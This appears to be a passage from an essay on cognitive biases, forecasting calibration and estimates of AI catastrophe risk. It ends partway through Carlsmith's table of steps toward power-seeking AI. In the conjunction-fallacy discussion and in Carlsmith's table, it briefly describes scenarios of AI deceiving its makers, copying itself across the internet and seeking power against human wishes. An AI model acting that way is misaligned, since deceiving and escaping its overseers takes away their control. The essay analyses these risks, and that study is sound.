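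He used scope neglect to explain why a much larger catastrophe hardly makes people more determined to prevent it. Raising the death toll from ten million to a hundred million changes how they feel very little. He had also noticed that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer can discuss the end of humanity calmly. He thought they were reacting to the description of an event more than to the event itself, and they know the phrase "end of the world" from myths and films. To answer why so few people are doing anything about the danger if it is real, he cited an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Of people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it. People look to others for signs of alarm while trying to look calm themselves.

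An expert's stated odds don't settle a question, because people who state extreme odds are wrong far more often than those odds imply. Yudkowsky's rough rule was that when an expert gives odds of a million to one without statistics or a well-tested model to support them, the real odds are closer to twenty to one.

In much of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns about using this material, which he called "dangerous knowledge" because a person who knows many biases can find one in any unwelcome argument. He cited a study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments on both sides of gun control and affirmative action and became more convinced of what they already believed. The politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. He therefore told readers to look as hard for errors in their own ideas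 as in other people's, and to refute an opponent's facts before discussing the opponent's psychology. He also admitted that he used to say there was a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, a claim he now thought was "complete gibberish".

### From laboratory errors to intuitions about AI

Researchers studying cognitive biases could call an answer wrong because they had death statistics to compare it with, or because it broke a rule of logic. Nobody has a comparable check on the intuition that talk of AI causing human extinction is absurd. Psychologists can show that the intuition may come from an unreliable process, but unreliable processes often give the right answer.

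The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. If people would find extinction unthinkable whether or not it was a real danger, their finding it unthinkable has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. This removes a reason to feel safe but is not itself evidence of danger. Similarly, if people would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, their fear is weak evidence that the machines are dangerous.

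The community often went further and treated the weakness of intuition as a reason to trust explicit argument instead. But an explicit argument about AI needs premises, such as how likely a machine much more intelligent than people is to share human goals. No data give this probability, so people have to estimate it with the same fallible judgment that leads them astray in the Linda problem. People also tend to overestimate the probability that a long argument is correct when each step seems plausible. Experts can develop reliable intuitions in fields where they get quick and regular feedback, but nobody has had any feedback on human extinction, whether they rely on sceptical intuitions or long arguments.

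### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that most of the supposed errors aren't errors. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he points out that for a frequentist, probability theory doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. He argues that Kahneman and Tversky therefore called people irrational for departing from one disputed interpretation of probability.

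He also argued that people do much better when the question is about frequencies. In two experiments by Klaus Fiedler, 91% and 83% of participants made the usual mistake about Linda. Fiedler then told people that some number of women, 100 in one of the experiments, fitted her description, and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The share who made the mistake fell to 22% and 17%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found a similar effect with a medical problem much like the mammogram one. Only 12% of Stanford students solved it when it asked for one person's chance of having a disease, but 76% did when it asked about numbers of people out of 1,000. That rose to 92% when students first marked the people on a grid of squares.

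Overconfidence also disappeared when people estimated frequencies. In one of Gigerenzer's experiments, people were on average 67% confident in their answers to general knowledge questions, but got only 52% right. When he asked them after each set of 50 questions how many they had got right, their estimates averaged 52%.

Kahneman and Tversky could reply that they had found the effect of frequencies themselves. In their 1983 paper, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting makes people picture individuals, so they notice that one group lies inside the other. On this view, the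 frequency question supplies a hint, and people who answer wrongly without it still make a real mistake.

When the two sides argued again in 1996, Gigerenzer complained in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that Kahneman and Tversky had misread him as claiming that presenting problems as frequencies makes every illusion disappear. He said he objected to their narrow idea of sound reasoning and to heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". Some studies have found that frequencies improve judgment, some that they make it worse, and many that they change little.

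Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument that these are errors. A percentage of men in a survey is already a frequency, and a die can be rolled repeatedly, so a frequentist has to call those answers wrong too. The rule that people broke in the Linda problem also holds in nearly every alternative to standard probability theory, including Shafer's. But Gigerenzer was right that the errors depend heavily on wording. Yudkowsky's statement that the conjunction fallacy had survived every test meant to disprove it is true only in the sense that some people made the mistake in each test. A reader could easily take it to mean that most people can't avoid the mistake.

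This is awkward for the community's thinking about AI, because human extinction can happen only once. People could imagine a hundred planets like ours, but nobody has observed any such planets to count. If Gigerenzer is right that the mind handles frequencies well and single events badly, then neither intuitive dismissals of AI risk nor worried people's estimates of p(doom) deserve much trust.

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) argued that the main result of the causes-of-death study, which had used 39 students and 41 causes, was a statistical illusion. If people's guesses contain random error, their guesses for the rarest causes will be too high on average and those for the most common too low, much as the sons of very tall men are usually shorter than their fathers. A 2005 repeat of the study with 45 people found the same curve, but when the researchers predicted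 the true figures from the guesses, people seemed to underestimate the rare causes. This is a good objection to the claim that people generally exaggerate small risks. It is less clear how random error would explain why people's mistakes matched newspaper coverage, so availability may well still explain that pattern.

He also doubted that biases do people much harm. A review by Hal Arkes and colleagues covered over 100 studies of people with circular preferences and found no case of anyone repeatedly exploiting such a person, as a bookmaker would in a Dutch book argument. He denied that biases are permanent, since a short training in frequencies raised the share of 160 gynaecologists who could interpret a mammogram from 21% to 87%.

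### What the replication crisis removed and what survived

Soon after Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, psychologists began to find that they could not reproduce many published results in their field. The worst failures were in social priming, where researchers had claimed that cues people barely notice can greatly change their behaviour, for instance that people walk more slowly after reading words related to old age. Such findings had encouraged the community's early hope that knowing about their biases would make people much more effective.

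Kahneman had endorsed this priming research in his 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which was widely read in the community. Simons and Chabris (2023), in *Suspect primes*, cite his chapter on priming as an example of how surprisingly strong effects can persuade even people who should know better. By 2012 he had begun to doubt the results, and he wrote to a leading priming researcher about them that year, according to Replication Index.

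Five years later, in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and two colleagues audited the chapter. The chapter relied on 12 articles reporting 31 studies, according to the Mind Hacks blog post *The Social Priming Studies in “Thinking Fast and Slow” are not very replicable* (2017). All 31 studies had found a significant effect. But the auditors estimated that their median power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was only about 57%. At that power, only about 18 of the 31 would be expected to find a significant effect, even if every effect were real. Researchers had probably left failed studies unpublished or tried different analyses until one produced a significant result.

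Kahneman (2017) replied in the comments under the audit that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He added that this was especially ironic because his first paper with Tversky was about researchers who trust results from samples that are too small. *Registered Replication Report* (2018) described a large replication of a classic priming experiment. People who had worked with mostly hostile sentences rated ambiguous behaviour 0.08 points less hostile than people who had seen few hostile sentences. The original theory predicted the opposite, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

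The older experiments held up much better. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples from several countries. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring and Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people take more risks when the same choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. An eleventh had weak support. The two that failed were both priming effects, in which seeing an American flag or banknotes was supposed to change people's political attitudes. The study did not test the Linda problem, the planning fallacy or the question about birds, so its results don't show whether those findings replicate.

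Anchoring is strong but not universal. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a series of retests in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for everyday goods less than in the original study, or not at all. A field experiment with peanuts and sports cards found no effect. The newest evidence is *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), which reports four studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Their estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high hints. But the effect largely vanished in the two studies that departed from the classic format by using a visual scale or a choice between two options.

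Those four studies also undermine the usual explanation of anchoring, which Yudkowsky gave in his chapter, that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. If that were so, people in a hurry should stay closer to the number, but Röseler and colleagues found no sign that they do. The test wasn't perfect, because people given a time limit in the river study answered about twice as fast but didn't report feeling much more hurried.

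The Linda problem finding has held up, but in a weaker form. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found significantly fewer mistakes than Tversky and Kahneman when people were offered a small reward for the right answer. The error rate fell dramatically when participants could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three rather than two. This is modestly encouraging for a community whose members spend much of their time arguing with one another, though someone in the group has to recognize the right answer and say so.

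The collapse of social priming research does little damage to Yudkowsky's chapter, because his main examples come from other research. His most vulnerable claim is that films such as *The Terminator* contaminate people's expectations about AI. He reasoned that if a brief glance at a number can shift a judgment, a whole film should shift it much more. That may be true, but the number effect, known as anchoring, can disappear after a small change in how people give their answers. Anchoring experiments with questions about rivers or African countries are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a film.

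### Whether the surviving biases favour alarm or complacency

Yudkowsky listed about ten ways bias might explain why people do so little about extinction. Given that question, it was natural that they all lead to complacency, but the same biases can also lead people to overrate the risk from AI.

Availability can bias judgments of AI risk in either direction, because nobody remembers an extinction but almost everyone remembers a film about murderous robots. Judging AI by a single good or bad feeling made Yudkowsky ignore its dangers, and the same habit would make someone who dislikes the technology exaggerate them. Anchoring pulls people's estimates towards the first number they hear. A newcomer who learns that a respected friend has a p(doom) of 50% will probably settle on a higher figure than one whose friend says 1%. The wording of a survey question can also change forecasts, even those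 of AI researchers.

Scope neglect is an error in valuing outcomes, not in judging their probability. People who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning and $88 to save 200,000 have put almost no value on the extra birds. If people make the same error with human lives, society will spend too little on preventing extinction at any given level of risk, but the risk itself may still be small.

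The planning fallacy suggests that AI developers will take longer than they expect to build what they promise, which would delay the danger, but also that safety researchers will be late. Which delay matters more depends on which group is further behind, and we can't infer that from studies of students' theses.

The conjunction fallacy is the hardest to interpret. In the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asked readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Stories in which an AI deceives its makers, copies itself across the internet and builds a secret weapon are full of details, so by this reasoning they should sound more likely than they are. But the two groups of forecasters in Istanbul only contradicted each other, which doesn't show which group was wrong. The group that read about an invasion of Poland may have estimated too high, or the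 other group may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations. In the same way, someone asked only whether AI will cause a catastrophe may answer too low because they can't think of a way it could happen.

How one divides up the problem also matters. A sceptic can describe catastrophe as requiring several things to happen together, in which people build a very capable AI, it has harmful aims, nobody notices, and nobody can stop it. The combination is less likely than any one of these events. A worried person can describe survival in the same way, since it requires every developer to get every powerful system right, year after year. Both apply the rule about conjunctions correctly. They disagree about which outcome needs more things to happen, and they have to settle that by studying AI. Yudkowsky made the same point about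 how fast an AI might grow in ability, which he called a technical question that no amount of psychology could answer.

The likely direction of error therefore depends a good deal on the person. An official who has never thought about AI risk should worry most about underestimating it, because of availability bias and the calm of colleagues. Someone who has spent years reading vivid accounts of AI takeover, among friends who find them convincing, should worry about overestimating it. The people in the smoky room took their cue from the others there, and in a room full of alarmed people the same habit would presumably spread alarm.

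## Calibration, scoring rules and attempts to train judgment

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish two standards of good judgment. Judgments are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and logic, and correspondent if they agree with the facts. The Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem and the Linda problem are all about coherence. To find out whether the rationalist community's habits bring people closer to the facts, someone has to record predictions and compare them with what happens.

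### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check a person's calibration is to group their forecasts by stated probability and count how often the forecasts in each group came true. If only 75% of the events they called 90% likely happened, they are overconfident.

Measuring calibration requires a fairly large number of predictions. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 90% will get all ten right about 35% of the time, and eight or fewer right about 26% of the time. Ten predictions can expose severe overconfidence, but they can hardly distinguish someone whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time from someone whose come true 80% of the time.

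Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town, and over ten days it rains on five. Ann says every morning that the chance of rain is 50%. She is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knew the climate could have said the same. Ben looks at the sky before he forecasts. On five mornings he says 80%, and it rains on four of those days. On the other five he says 20%, and it rains on one. He is as well calibrated as Ann and much more useful. Carla sees the same signs as Ben and leans the same way each morning, but she says 99% and 1%, so she is overconfident.

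### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any that didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)², or 0.08, if it rains and 1.28 if it stays dry. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Many forecasters count only the first of the two squares, which halves every score.

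The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is −log₂ p, so a forecast of 50% always costs 1. Ben pays 0.32 on each of the eight days when he leans the right way and 2.32 on each of the two when he doesn't. These are the averages over the ten days, with lower scores better:

| | Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
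|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every day | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Carla | 99% or 1% | 0.39 | 1.34 |

Ben scores best under both rules, but Carla beats Ann only on the Brier score, where her skill at predicting the weather outweighs her overconfidence. On the logarithmic score, Ann does better. If Carla had said 100% and 0%, her Brier score would have risen only to 0.40, but her logarithmic penalty would have been infinite, because she would have given a probability of zero to something that happened.

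The Brier score also splits into parts that explain the ranking:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Let f be the probability stated in a group of forecasts, o the share of that group that came true, and ō the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is twice the average of (f − o)², resolution is twice the average of (o − ō)², and variability is 2ō(1 − ō). Variability depends on the town's weather and is 0.5 for all three people. Ann has no calibration error and no resolution, since it rained on her 50% days exactly as often as on days in general. Ben's resolution is 0.18, which lowers his score to 0.32. Carla has the same resolution, but calibration error adds 0.07 to her score.

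Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score if they state what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, a rule that sets the penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes that rain is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

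The logarithmic score is connected to Bayes' theorem because the difference between two forecasters' total scores gives the likelihood ratio between them. Over the ten days, Ann's total penalty is 2.8 points higher than Ben's, so Ben's forecasts made the actual sequence of wet and dry days about 7 times (2 to the power 2.8) as probable as Ann's did. Someone who began with even odds on which of the two was the better guide should now be about 87% sure that it is Ben.

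The choice of rule matters most for unlikely events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance and one who had given it 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score (1.96 and 2.00), but the second forecaster's logarithmic penalty is twice the first's (13.3 and 6.6).

### Games, bets and public predictions

The simplest form of practice is a calibration game. Players typically answer factual questions and say how sure they are of each answer, or give a range that they are 90% sure contains it. The game then compares their confidence with their results. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder within effective altruism, trained this way, and the organization commissioned a more extensive game for them, which it also released to the public. Players get feedback on hundreds of probability estimates within hours. But trivia questions have settled answers, so these games give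 no practice at finding and weighing news.

Public predictions are closer to the real task. For several years, Scott Alexander posted a list of predictions at the start of the year, on subjects from elections to his own life, and gave each a percentage probability. A year later he counted how many had come true at each level of confidence. He was usually close to calibrated, though most levels had only a dozen or two predictions. He also chose his own questions, and a person who mostly predicts things he knows well will look better than one who takes whatever questions come.

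Careless claims can lose people money when they have to bet on them. A person who offers three-to-one odds on a claim should be at least 75% sure of it. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", a phrase the community likes to repeat. A prediction market combines many such bets into a single price. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents suggests a probability of about 62%. Robin Hanson promoted these markets long before Overcoming Bias existed, and designed a widely used kind based on the logarithmic score.

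On Metaculus, a forecasting site that many people in the community use, forecasters compete for reputation rather than money. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) uses 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 Metaculus questions to illustrate how scoring only the settled questions can mislead. For example, a hundred questions of the form "Will this happen by 2050?" might each have a forecast of 10%. If two of the events have happened after two years and the other 98 questions are still open, anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that events forecast at 10% happened every time. Only 35 of the Metaculus questions had a deadline later than the day the researchers collected the data, yet those 35 visibly shifted the calibration curve. Questions about when AI will reach some milestone often have this form, so a forecaster's record on them can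 look too cautious merely because the deadlines haven't passed.

### The Good Judgment Project

Games and public lists show how well calibrated people are, but not whether practice made them so. Much better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the first two years. Its organizers built experiments into their entry, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported the results for 199 questions.

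In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of three groups. One group got no training. Another learned to imagine more possible futures and to make their probabilities add up. The third was trained in probability and learned to look for a reference class of similar past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned people to forecast alone, alone but able to see everyone's forecasts, or in teams that could discuss the questions online.

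Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. In the first week of a question, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.44 without training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50, so the untrained forecasters beat that baseline by only 0.06, compared with 0.10 for those with probability training.

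At the end of the year, the researchers took the top 2% of forecasters and put them together in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The average scores in the second year were:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
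| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in a team helped more than training did, and training helped people in teams less than people working alone. This fits the finding that people make fewer mistakes on the Linda problem when they can discuss it. The superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been luck. Part of their advantage was calibration, but Mellers and colleagues attribute much of it to resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

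It is less clear why the superforecasters were so good. They had shown talent, they worked with other talented people, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Nobody randomly assigned top performers to ordinary teams, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Over the four years of the tournament, training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. The effects were modest, but the training took only an hour and the benefit lasted for months. In the final year, the organizers asked trained forecasters to mark which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate, while lessons about political science made no detectable difference. Forecasters chose which lessons to apply, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. Taking part in an earlier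 year didn't improve people's scores, but updating a forecast on the same question did. Calibration was worst for forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when made early in a question's life.

The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken two hours of tests to get in, and 83% of them were men. They may not represent people in general, but they probably resemble LessWrong readers fairly well.

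A single event is not enough to judge a forecasting method, as one question shows. In September 2011 the organizers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

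The superforecasters now sell their forecasts through a company, Good Judgment, which still publishes comparisons. The company's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for them on 16 races, against 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters stayed ahead either way. The company has an interest in the result, and the races were all held on one day, so they are not independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so one correct hunch about the national mood could account for most of the difference.

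### Debiasing experiments and CFAR's workshops

*Better forecasting* calls the Good Judgment result a rare exception in a field with limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. Just telling people about a bias seems to help least. Teaching them a procedure, such as considering the opposite of what they believe, tends to help more, and repeated feedback also helps. This suggests that reading the Sequences is probably not enough on its own to improve someone's judgment.

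The best-known laboratory success is a 2015 study by the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that let them make biased judgments and then gave them personal feedback. Across two experiments, the training covered six biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both points. But the tests used the kind of question that the training had prepared people for, so people who improved may still miss the same biases elsewhere, such as in an argument with a colleague.

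CFAR tried to teach skills that people would use outside the classroom. Participants in its early workshops, which lasted several days, practised making plans of the form "when this happens, I will do that". They also imagined that a project had already failed and asked what had gone wrong, and listed the purposes of a regular activity to see whether something else would serve those purposes better. The early teaching included Bayes' theorem and calibration, but much of the curriculum was about getting things done, and later versions relied increasingly on consulting one's intuitions.

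Scott Alexander had questioned the value of rationality training in 2009, before CFAR existed. He granted that ordinary good sense is valuable, but he found little sign that the advanced techniques discussed on LessWrong had made anyone more successful. He guessed that the correlation between this kind of rationality and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. One reason was that people often know what they should do but don't do it, and a better grasp of probability doesn't help with that.

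Defenders of the workshops could accept most of Alexander's argument. Anna Salamon, later one of CFAR's founders, argued in 2010 that people seldom take even the obvious steps towards their goals, such as asking how they would know whether they were succeeding. If so, people had plenty of room to improve, and they lacked practice at applying what they knew. Alexander had judged a community of readers, whereas CFAR was offering exercises. This reply was reasonable, but somebody still needed to test whether the exercises helped.

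To test whether its workshops worked, CFAR surveyed more than a hundred participants before a workshop and again about a year later. On average they reported being somewhat more satisfied with their lives and emotionally steadier. But the survey had no control group, so the participants might have improved anyway. People may well sign up for a self-improvement course when life is going badly, and things often get better without help. Participants had also spent several days and a good deal of money on the workshop, which gave them a motive to think it had worked. Life satisfaction is also an odd measure of rationality. CFAR neither randomly assigned people to training nor scored their predictions afterwards, though the Good Judgment Project had shown that researchers could do both.

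By 2014 people who had been to a CFAR workshop often said the main benefit was the company of other alumni. At the end of 2016 CFAR announced it would concentrate on people who might work on AI safety. In 2022 Salamon, who had led the attempt to develop an art of rationality that worked, wrote about why CFAR hadn't got further. CFAR ran few public workshops after 2020, but announced new ones in 2025.

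Alexander's 2009 estimate has held up rather well. The training with the best evidence takes less than an hour, makes forecasts somewhat more accurate, and has no known effect on whether people achieve their goals.

### AI systems against superforecasters

Superforecasters are also the human standard for AI forecasting. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions, to measure how well AI systems predict future events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

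Nine months later the gap had nearly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines several models' forecasts. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the other two companies' systems the figure was around 15%, so they may well have been slightly behind.

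ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May. It takes the rest from forecasting sites and prediction markets. These more often call for judgment about one-off events, and in July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, though much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it concedes that the estimate gets less reliable with time. However, a commenter on the institute's 2025 results pointed out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

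Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows them the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) tested this on 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A high rank on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, for the humans as well as the AI systems.

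Metaculus runs a separate contest in which the humans are up to date. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. The four best individual forecasters were still human. Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench are mostly fair, but they don't apply to this result. The best AI systems now seem to be about level with the best people on standard forecasting questions.

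In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) explains why he changed his mind, though he now works with an AI forecasting company and so isn't neutral. He has come to think that judgment that is hard to quantify matters less than he believed. People often use it because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. If he is right, forecasting tournaments reward much the same use of historical frequencies that the Good Judgment training taught, and people were limited mainly by the time it takes.

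### From short-range questions to other subjects

The questions in the Good Judgment tournament stayed open for 102 days on average. The community is interested in calibration partly because it hopes that people who do well on such questions will also be worth listening to about how AI will develop over the coming decades.

Prediction markets show that calibration can differ a good deal between topics. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed trades on 429,000 contracts from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Le measured calibration with an exponent, b. Raising the odds implied by a price to the power b gives odds corrected to match what happened. If b is 1, prices are calibrated. If it is above 1, they are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme.

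On Kalshi, b was 1.83 for political contracts with a few days to a week left. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, and raising those odds to the power b gives about 4.7 to 1, so the event was about 83% likely. For weather contracts in their last hour, b was 0.69, and the same price meant only about 64%. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, but b reached 1.74 with more than a month to go. Traders may be reluctant to tie up money for months to earn a few cents, so some of this miscalibration may reflect how markets work more than how well traders judge. Still, the accuracy of next-day sports prices was not a good reason to trust political prices equally.

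*The knowability of the future* reports better calibration. Across about a million contracts on four platforms, in twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years, it finds that events given a particular probability happened about that often. This conflicts with the previous result less than it seems to, because when researchers pool many subjects, prices that are too cautious in one can offset prices that are too extreme in another. More detailed analyses in the same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

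Superforecasters' skill seems to carry over only partly to questions about existential risk and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well as subject experts on 38 short-range questions from the tournament. But Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that they were among the groups that underestimated recent AI progress the most. Their habit of starting from base rates, which works well when the world changes slowly, may have contributed to this error.

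AI forecasters face the same uncertainty. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks they now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the task is to learn how quickly their performance declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, which are hard to score because only one of the two conditions, victory or defeat, occurs.

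For distant events there is often no record to check. Open Philanthropy looked at old long-range forecasts and found many too vague to grade. A forecast from 1964 said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. One from 1983 said that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000, but did not define "large" or "significant". More careful wording would fix this for future forecasts, but forecasters will still wait decades for their scores. Some critics argue that no possible record could show who is good at predicting an event as rare as human extinction.

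## Putting a probability on AI catastrophe

The term p(doom) refers to a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. It began as an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay that argues against stating such numbers. The term became widely known in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the danger. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a figure of 15%, which she considered optimistic.

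### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to produce a p(doom) is to think about the question and name a number, but the number can depend enormously on how someone asks. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Whatever the true figure is, at least one of those medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, and adds that asking for a percentage may push estimates up because people rarely use percentages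 below 1.

Another way to estimate the probability is to average a group's answers, but the result depends on the kind of average. Suppose five people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 24%. Some forecasters prefer to convert the answers to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 7%. Cosmos Institute puts the mean among surveyed AI researchers at about 14%, but a few very worried people can pull a mean well above what most respondents said.

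The estimates of well-known people and groups cover almost the whole scale. Several of these come from Cosmos Institute's essay and from Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten:

| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95–100% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | AI destroys all humans before 2100 |
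| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | AI causes a global catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
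| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | AI wipes out humanity |

These people weren't all answering the same question, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction and some of the estimates have no date. But differences in wording can't explain a range from 0% to over 95%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

A third way is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The best-known example is by a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. These are his estimates for the period up to 2070:

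| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against our wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
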